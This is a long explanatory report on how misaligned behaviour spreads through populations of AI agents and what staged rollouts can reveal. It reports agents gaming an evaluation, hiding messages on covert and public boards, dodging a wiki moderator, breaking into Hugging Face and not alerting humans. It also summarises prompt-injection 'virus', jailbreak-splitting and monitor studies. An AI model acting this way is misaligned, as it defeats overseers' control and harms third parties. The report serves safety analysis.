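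Gradual exposure can still reveal the danger in time, because chains get longer well before the threshold, and an operator can detect this by working out which agent passed the habit to which. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, developed this approach for diseases that people catch from animals and then pass on weakly. The sizes of the chains show how easily such a disease spreads between people, but the total number of cases can't, because it doesn't separate infections caught from animals from those caught from people. If the average chain contains m cases, the best estimate of R is 1 − 1/m.

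Suppose the operator of the office agents finds 17 affected agents at the 10% stage. Ten discovered the shortcut by themselves and seven picked it up from another agent. The average chain has 1.7 agents, so R is about 0.41. This is well below 1, but R is proportional to p, so the estimate for full release is ten times as high, or 4.1. Dividing p by R puts the threshold at about 24% exposure. An estimate from 17 cases is rough, but it is enough to justify stopping to investigate.

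The method needs a fair number of first cases. At the 1% stage, a single first case has a 96% chance of producing no secondary cases. A hundred first cases would produce about four secondary cases, which would suggest an R of about 4 at full release.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith tested the method on monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, where investigators had traced each patient's contacts. They estimated R at 0.30 from the chain sizes alone, the same figure they got from the full contact tracing. The number of human cases later rose about twentyfold, and chain sizes could help show whether the virus had become better at spreading between people. They also calculated how large a single chain should be to cause alarm. If R had not changed, the largest of 100 chains would have fewer than 17 cases 95% of the time. A chain of 31 or more cases would mean that R had almost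 certainly risen.

Poor records can distort the estimate in either direction. If the operator misses cases at random, the chains look too short and R looks too low. If it investigates thoroughly but only after noticing a problem, it finds most of the long chains and misses many single cases, so R looks too high. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found the method fairly reliable when investigators detect at least 80% of cases. Chains that are still growing also look too short. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* had to correct for this when estimating R from clusters of patients. An operator who reviews a stage after two weeks has the same problem.

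Agents should be easier to trace than people, since software can log every file that an agent reads. But the log has to show where each agent picked up the behaviour. Ten agents that read the same misleading web page may look like a chain of ten when they are ten first cases, and the operator would then overestimate R. Operators can also trace behaviour only within their own systems, so an agent that picked it up at another company would look like a first case.

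### Hubs, clusters and repeated exposure

The calculation so far assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. In practice, one agent may maintain a document that a whole company reads. Suppose 90% of agents have 5 contacts each and 10% (the hubs) have 55, for an average of 10. The hubs account for 55% of all contacts, so they are much more likely than other agents both to pick up the habit and to pass it on. An agent that catches the habit from a contact has, on average, 31.5 other contacts, compared with 9 if every agent had 10 contacts. If the habit spreads through 4% of contacts, R is 1.26 with hubs and 0.36 without them.

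A cautious operator may well keep the new system away from the most widely read agents until late in the rollout, because mistakes there would do the most damage. The R measured in the early stages would then be too low for the full network, and multiplying it by the increase in p would not correct the error.

Uneven spread also makes quiet stages more common. Suppose nine in ten agents pass the habit to nobody, and the tenth passes it to twenty on average. R is still 2, as at the 50% stage, but a habit that starts in one agent now dies out about 92% of the time instead of 20%.

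*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports uneven spread of a harmful instruction planted in simulated groups of 30 personal assistants, which ran on language models and whose users exchanged documents. Early in the runs, the reproduction number, R, was between 1.3 and 2.1, and it fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the instruction to no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the spread. The three assistants that spread it furthest were each the most widely read in their run.

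In one run, a single document was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after its author wrote it. Some chains of transmission paused for more than 20 steps and resumed when someone opened an old file. Resetting an assistant therefore did not end an outbreak, because the next affected document could restart it. The experiment tested a deliberate attack on simulated users, so its values of R may not apply to habits that arise by accident, but ordinary shared files would preserve those habits too.

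A habit spreads more slowly when agents deal mostly with others in their own cluster, because affected agents keep reaching the same colleagues. Clustering also changes what the operator can learn from an early stage. If the operator gives the system to 1% of users at random, R is 0.04. If the operator instead gives it to everybody in 1% of offices, p is 100% inside those offices and R starts near 4, so the habit would spread through an office and the operator would see it. But spread between offices has its own threshold. An affected office that would pass the habit to two others at full release would pass it to an average of only 0.02 others at the 1% stage.

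An agent may also ignore a habit it sees once but copy it after seeing it several times. Sociologists call this complex contagion. Suppose each agent has ten contacts and takes the shortcut in a given week only if at least two of them took it the week before. At full release, if 2% of agents take the shortcut in the first week, the habit dies out. If 3% do, the share taking it each week is roughly 3%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 7%, 15%, 47% and 98%.

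A 20% stage would not reveal this. Even if every agent in the stage started with the habit, the share that had it would fall to 62% after a week, then to 36%, 16% and 4%, because most agents would have too few contacts running the same system. The habit can't sustain itself below an exposure share of about 32%. Counting secondary cases doesn't help either, because one affected agent can't spread the habit by itself. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) study conformity as a cause of misbehaviour in groups of agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. Conventions among language models can tip in a similar way.

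### Experiments with language-model agents

In an early simulation of such spread, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), up to a million agents chatted in random pairs after one manipulated image was placed in a single agent's memory. Nearly all the agents were behaving harmfully after 27 to 31 rounds of chat. A larger population gave little protection, because the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the population. With perfect transmission and no recovery, a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than a million.

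Gu and colleagues also worked out when the spread stops. In each round, half the agents ask questions and half answer. An affected agent that asks passes the image on with probability β, and every affected agent recovers with probability γ. The spread dies out if β ≤ 2γ. This is equivalent to the usual threshold of R ≤ 1, because an agent stays affected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks questions in half of them, so R = β/(2γ). If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R is 4. Either making agents recover four times as fast or cutting exposure to 25% of its original level would bring R down to 1. The simulation used LLaVA-1.5, a weak model by current standards, and an image that the researchers had built to spread, so it provides little evidence about how readily today's agents affect each other.

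*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026), a study from Tencent, tested more recent models in 20 scenarios from areas such as software releases, refunds and medical privacy. Each agent faced every scenario in three versions: a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, and unfinished work in which another agent had already set out to do the harmful thing. In the main comparison of four models, agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases when given the other agent's unfinished work.

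Models were also more likely to do the harmful thing when they took over the unfinished work from another agent than when they were asked directly. For GLM-5.3, the rates were 55% and 20%. An operator who tested it only with normal tasks and harmful requests would therefore have underestimated how easily it follows a bad example.

In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, R is the number of agents an affected agent hands work to, multiplied by the chance that each one takes up the unsafe plan. If that chance is 40%, R exceeds 1 once an affected agent hands work to more than 2.5 others, and if it is 95%, slightly more than one is enough. But Wu and colleagues warn against reading R directly from their results, because an agent that takes a harmful action doesn't necessarily pass the plan on. They tested only one handover and did not show self-sustaining spread. They also generated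 the unsafe work with a modified model, so it may be more or less persuasive than the mistakes agents make naturally. Each agent ran each version of a scenario only once. Even if no harm occurs in 20 normal tasks, the true rate of harm could be as high as 13.9%.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, did follow ideas through several handovers, with more reassuring results. They used an automated search to find messages that would persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. In a team of six coding agents, many ideas spread when the first agent could message all the others. When it could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas usually got no further. In a second setting, where agents met briefly in pairs and kept only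 their files between meetings, some messages survived ten handovers, though the idea often changed along the way.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them. Warned agents often also persuaded the affected agent to delete the message. Agents with work to do were less likely to pass ideas on, because they became absorbed in it and forgot. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of users at its peak. They found several attempts to start self-spreading ideas there, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

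Under the threshold model, the warning is a strong defence because it doesn't have to reach every agent. If R is 4, making just over 75% of agents immune is enough to stop an outbreak. This has the same effect as holding the rollout just below 25%, but everyone can still use the product. However, an operator can add the warning only to its own agents. If those agents interact mostly with other companies' agents, R also depends on the precautions those companies take.

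In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson interprets this research as showing that the risks are "currently easy to mitigate". But he says it may instead show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really spread. He also notes that the strength of one real example, the spread of cheating among OpenAI's test agents in 2026, is not yet clear.

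Later work found a kind of spread that is harder to stop. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a harmful goal that it could not yet carry out, then checked whether a later agent with no such goal found it in the stored notes and acted on it. This happened in 71% of runs without a defence and in 34% when a second model audited the notes. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents often left the goal in ordinary files instead, and it still succeeded in 11% of runs.

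If those defences cut R in the same proportion, auditing would reduce it from 4 to about 1.9, which is still enough for an outbreak, and removing the memory tool would reduce it to about 0.6. Das and colleagues tested one handover and planted the goal through the first agent's instructions, so their figures don't show how often agents would develop such goals by themselves. Their result suggests that a defence against messages from strangers may not be enough when the harmful text looks like an agent's own notes. This doesn't contradict Papadopoulos and colleagues, because the two studies did not test the same warning.

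Other forms of influence may be even harder to detect. *Thought Virus* reports that a bias planted in one agent, through words with no apparent connection to it, weakened but persisted as it spread through a network of six agents. In the three-player games of *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. Reinforcing traits the model already had reduced the drift.

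Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that misalignment may arise well into a deployment, so checks on the newly trained model can miss it. An early rollout stage can miss it for the same reason. By the time a harmful idea is widespread, the operator may not be able to reverse the release one agent at a time. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that the operator would have to reset most of the affected agents at once, or the rest would spread the idea again.

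### Populations that grow through cooperation

In all these examples, people decide how many agents there are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers what would happen if misaligned agents could break into other computers and start more agents there. In its October 2026 model, the agents make one joint attempt in each period, and shutdowns and expired budgets remove some agents. If a period's losses are 10% of the population and a successful attempt adds 50%, the population grows when more than 20% of attempts succeed.

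If agents work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are, so a large population grows or shrinks at the same rate as a small one. When agents cooperate, though, a larger group can explore more possibilities and share what it finds, so the population grows only above a minimum size. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

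In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need 20% to sustain their population, so the population would decline in a laboratory test. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

It would be difficult to find the threshold from small tests. The threshold would fall to about 86 agents if the gain from cooperation were twice as large, and rise to about 13,400 if the gain were half as large. Yet groups of eight agents would succeed in 5.5% of attempts with the doubled gain and 8.9% with the halved gain, compared with 7.8% in the original example. Telling the original example apart from the one with the halved gain would take thousands of attempts.

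The model also leaves out some limits on growth by assuming that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one and that the agents never run short of computers to take over. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and don't claim that any current system is near such a threshold. They recommend "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment and measure how success changes with group size. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents.

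## OpenAI's isolated test agents that began to cooperate in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents each worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation involved no public rollout or customers, but it is the best documented case of a large group of agents doing something they probably would not have managed separately.

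The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal store, where agents could see traces of one another.

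Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The other account was OpenAI's own technical report. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product.

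### How the message board grew

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

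Agents mostly found the board by searching the store, without another agent passing anything to them, so the reproduction number describes the spread poorly even though it resembles an epidemic. Consistent with this, 53 agents posted in the first three hours and only 23 more in the next three, when an epidemic would normally have been speeding up. Some agents had also started a separate board about five hours earlier, so removing the main board's founder would probably have made little difference.

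### What scale contributed

Many of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as the others to be discussed. An agent stuck on such a task looked for a way to cheat. With hundreds of agents stuck at once, it made sense for them to work together to find a general method that would let them all pass.

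Running so many agents at once also meant that several had the same task. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the founder's task and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator.

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents, but if it launched 30,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, each task would have about 33. In a 1% trial with 300 agents, an agent would have only about a 28% chance of sharing its task with another. If the same 4% of agents reached the board, the board would have 12 members, and the founder would probably have no other agent to take over its work.

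Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board. A small trial could also have included long runs. The long-running model that OpenAI paused had already shown how much one agent might do with enough time.

Division of labour is harder to reproduce in a small trial. The main coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans. Some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and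 then went ahead.

Some agents also put their own tasks at risk for the group. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, reasoning that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team" but would forfeit its own chance. It agreed after others urged it to. Many volunteers had less to lose because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

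Such experiments make more sense in a large group, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that an agent would otherwise pass its task, that an experiment has a 50% chance of ending its run, and that the result raises every other agent's chance of passing by one percentage point. The agent that runs the experiment gives up half a pass on average. The rest of the group gains about a tenth of a pass if there are 11 other agents on the board, which is too little to justify the experiment, but seven passes if there are 700. The gain equals the loss at 50 other agents, so a trial with 12 agents would give no sign that agents might start making such sacrifices in a larger group.

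Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They did not test this by experiment, and they could not tell how much of the coordination was useful, though some of it clearly was not. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. The group spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI did not run. An agent that had simply submitted the flag would have passed.

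### How many joined the attack

The agents became interested in Hugging Face as a possible source of information about how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the company's production systems and obtained private data. The share of board members taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%.

The 90% figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 58% of all the agents that ever used the board joined the attack. In the invented example, 700 of the 30,000 agents would be just over 2%. So an operator could not take 90% as the chance that an ordinary agent would join such an attack. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the members may have been unusually easy to persuade.

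Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents resisted. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, a veto the proposing agent accepted. But a search of all the transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

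Other groups of agents have corrected themselves to some extent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents worked on mathematics problems and had an official bulletin board. Cheating emerged after one agent found a flaw in the evaluation, and other agents later challenged it without human intervention. No agent on the OpenAI board did the same. One possible reason is that nearly every agent there had an impossible task, whereas the mathematics problems ranged from easy to unsolved, so many of the DeepMind agents could make progress honestly.

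### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They identified a likely author for 99, and concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts are missing a little of what the agent did, partly because sandboxes restarted, so together they record only slightly more than 90% of that activity.

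The transcripts are less reliable. About 7% contain small passages that agents falsified while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

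OpenAI set the period for the investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators looked mainly at 7–13 July and did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

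Outside critics objected to these terms. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who wants "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they need. The criticism is fair, especially about the events that OpenAI excluded. But the main facts about the size of the group come from tens of thousands of recorded messages, not only from the investigators' judgement, and OpenAI also reports that the agents cooperated on a large scale.

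### The warnings that came first

OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another two months before the attack. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not find a file left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

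On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

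This case is good evidence for gradual exposure, because the failure first appeared when only a few agents were exchanging notes, and the alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. People saw the problem but misjudged it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or that the communication mattered. The company accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

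The mistake was understandable, because the early messages looked much less dangerous than what followed. It would have been hard to predict a group with coordinators, recruiters and volunteers from a note asking for a missing file. Counting incidents would not have helped much either. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind had risen sharply.

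The early exposure may also have made the later failure more likely. The internal model was still in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels. Replacing the store removed the messages but left the habit in the model. This undermines the premise that an operator can stop the harm by reversing a release. A company that trains its next model on what agents did during an early rollout stage could have the same problem, even if it shut that stage down.

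### Messages on a public wiki

Another group of OpenAI agents had left their messages in public. Fortune (2026) reported that these agents were taking timed tests and, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, had permission to browse the web. They used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, to share answers and ways to cheat.

Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents began posting links on 24 May and that a human moderator deleted them as spam on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

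Nolan gives a total of more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. On either count, most of the activity came in that one week. This may be because the board became much more useful once enough agents were reading it, or because OpenAI started more agents in mid-June. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many agents were running each day.

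The researchers who found the pages saw visits from addresses linked to OpenAI shortly before the edits stopped, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about one improvised message board five days before the on-call staff decided that another didn't justify stopping a run. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only in September, after Reuters reported it.

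Volunteers soon reported finding agents' messages on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though many of the reports remained unconfirmed. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

The wiki's moderator, a counterparty, had seen the problem by 2 June, two weeks before the surge, but had no way of knowing that the spam came from an AI company's test. About half of these accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but the agents had chosen those names themselves. An operator that wants early warning needs some way for outsiders to recognise its agents and report them.

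### Would production safeguards have helped?

OpenAI stresses that the evaluation setup differed from its public products. To measure what the models could do, it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The agents also ran without the instructions OpenAI gives its production models and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen.

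After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the production setup reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

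These claims are plausible. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards but thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Still, OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for, and the hundredfold reduction applies to agents' individual behaviour. If 700 in 30,000 agents would join an attack without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction leaves 7. At the same rate, 7,000 agents would join in a public service with 30 million.

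How much harm those 7,000 could do would depend on whether they could find each other. Customers' agents don't normally share an internal software store, and most of their tasks can be completed, so such a group should be less likely to form. But the wiki episode shows that agents with web access can find a meeting place that their operator did not provide.

Better detection alone would also not have been enough. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and the staff who investigated its alert found the message board. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They therefore no longer have to prove that an unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous before they stop it.

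### From safe agents to safe groups

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the incident to argue that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. His clearest example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers used Claude to divide an espionage operation into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to separate Claude agents. An agent that would have refused the whole operation could accept its own piece, and a monitor that looked at one agent at a time could miss the operation's purpose.

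He also cites research showing that agents that each accept human correction can form a group that does not accept it. If that holds more widely, an operator cannot establish that a million agents are safe together by repeatedly testing one of them.

The OpenAI incident is weaker support for the argument than the hacking campaign, since many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they met. Anderson calls his claims about it somewhat speculative, because the monitoring was reduced and the public did not know how much safety training the models had received. He suggests that the group could have made matters worse, either because contact with the board changed how each agent behaved or because the group as a whole was less safe than its members.

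An operator would need different tests for these two possibilities. If reading the board changes an agent, the operator can show one agent a copy of the board and watch what it does. If the danger comes from how hundreds of agents divide the work, the operator has to run hundreds of agents.

Evidence is also mixed on how much more agents can do as a group. Anderson notes that in Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents did with the same amount of computing. He expects groups to have a larger advantage in real attacks, where they can try many things before the defenders respond and combine what different members have found. The Hugging Face attack fits this view, but there is no comparison with isolated agents given the same total amount of computing.

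The behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. During cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute, agents in separate runs used a public GitHub repository as a shared message board, according to Steptoe, a law firm. Most of the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. They left instructions and files that later agents used, so they could cooperate without running at the same time. Even a rollout with only a few agents active at any moment could therefore accumulate shared bad advice over several months.

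The most direct way to measure the effect of the number of agents would be to repeat the OpenAI evaluation in a properly sealed environment with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, keeping the tasks and the budget per agent the same. Nobody has published such a comparison. It would be difficult to run with the original model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its own researchers' access.

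## Group size in experiments with populations of language models

Although nobody has repeated OpenAI's evaluation with different numbers of agents, researchers have varied group size in simpler experiments. These are less realistic, but researchers can change the number of agents while keeping the model, task and instructions the same.

### The naming game

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the naming game, in which agents come to agree on a word without anyone choosing it for them. Suppose the words are "her" and "his". Each round goes like this:

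1. The computer picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word without seeing the other's choice. It has a record of its last five rounds, with both players' words and the points it won.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Both agents add the round to their records and drop the oldest one if they now have more than five.

The computer then picks another pair. The instructions tell agents to maximise their own points and don't mention a wider group, yet nearly every group ends up using a single word. Both words work equally well, so unbiased groups would settle on each about half the time.

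The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's August 2026 account from City St George's, University of London. Querying a language model for every move in a large group would cost too much. An agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the researchers instead measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word with each record. Simulated agents then used these probabilities to choose their words.

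Groups' preferences often differed from those of their individual members. Some groups of 24 exaggerated an existing preference, some developed one that no member had, and some settled on the word their members liked less. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences.

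An earlier study shows where such a bias can come from. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), Llama 3.1 agents chose between the letters Q and M. They had no significant preference in their first two rounds, but in the third they chose M 56% of the time. Much of the difference came from agents that had twice failed to match their partners. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, agents chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 85% of the time.

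A slight preference like this matters more in a large group. If 24 agents each choose M with a probability of 56%, a majority will still choose Q about one time in five. Among 1,000 agents, that happens less than one time in 10,000. Agents then tend to repeat whatever has worked, which turns an early lead into a convention. Large groups therefore settle predictably on the favoured word, while the outcome in small groups depends largely on luck.

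The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough when the choice was between "short" and "tall", while Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" needed a group of about 10,000. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed that preference. Some groups of intermediate size settled almost at once, by chance, while others stayed divided for a long time. An operator who briefly tested a group of intermediate size might see a disagreement that would disappear in a larger one.

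For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could calculate the outcome without simulating individual agents. If x_k is the share of agents with record k, it changes over time according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term counts agents losing record k, and the second counts agents acquiring it. The number of agents doesn't appear in the equation, which is why growth beyond a certain size makes no further difference.

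This is fairly encouraging for staged rollouts. A 1% stage of a service with a million users has 10,000 agents, and if they interacted only with each other, their behaviour would usually predict that of the full population. But if the operator scattered them among users of older software, they would seldom meet, and the stage would reveal little about the convention they would form together. The lookup table also shows that thorough tests of one agent can sometimes predict how a group will behave, but only because the agent has so few possible records. An office agent could have too many combinations of notes, files and messages for anyone to list.

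### Overturning a convention

Once a group has settled on a word, its agents remember only successes and usually keep using it. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always use the other word, and measured how many it took to make the rest of the group switch. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. The Llama 3 group had 48 agents, so 2% was a single agent. Similar experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

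The model is only one reason for this range. A minority must be larger to overturn a word that the agents favour, and the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory than the others. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured word without any committed agents.

A new version of an agent could be the committed minority. Suppose it always writes dates in a new format, the old version copies whatever format its contacts use, and the critical share is 16%. The two formats coexist when the rollout reaches 10% of agents, but at 20% the old agents switch too, including those of customers who never received the new version.

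The newcomers may have extra influence if they run on a better model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models in naming games across seven families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. In a canary release, the old version would gradually come to behave like the new one and so stop being an independent comparison.

The critical share also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on a network where about half had four or five contacts and a few had up to 100. The median critical share was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they were the least connected. A cautious operator who kept the new date format away from the best-connected agents could see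 the old format survive a 30% stage and wrongly conclude that the new version has little influence on other agents.

Most earlier experiments let every agent meet every other, which can make a convention look more stable than it is. For Phi agents using their favoured word, the median critical share was 29% when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had four fixed contacts. With Llama, the share rose from 24% to 31%, so an operator can't apply the same correction to every model.

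### Song recommendations and herding

Agents may also copy each other when they gain nothing by agreeing. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents recommend songs that a music generator had just produced. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents came from 13 models, and each had an invented personality with its own musical tastes.

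For each model, the researchers created 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. The other 16 had 720 agents each, and every agent saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight of these 16 worlds, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list. The design follows Music Lab, an experiment with human participants that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006.

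The agents copied each other heavily. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in each world departed from those of the independent agents, using

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is a song's share of recommendations in that world, q is its share among the independent agents, and the sum covers all 48 songs. If a song's share rises from 2% to 20%, for example, it adds about 0.46. The average across models was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also in order of popularity.

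Worlds with the same model and the same songs also ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, when songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' independent appeal did. Random halves of the independent agents, however, gave nearly the same ranking. Testing agents separately would therefore make their recommendations look very consistent. A rollout in one city would be a single world, so the same agents could produce different results in the next city.

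People copied too, but their mistakes tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the ranking moved closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment. Some of the language-model worlds moved closer and others moved further away, with an average change close to zero when the songs were ordered by popularity. The models might have corrected themselves given more time, but an operator couldn't count on that during a rollout stage.

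The comparison with people is only rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. More capable models copied less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence. But even the models that copied less did not reliably correct early errors.

### Sharing limited resources

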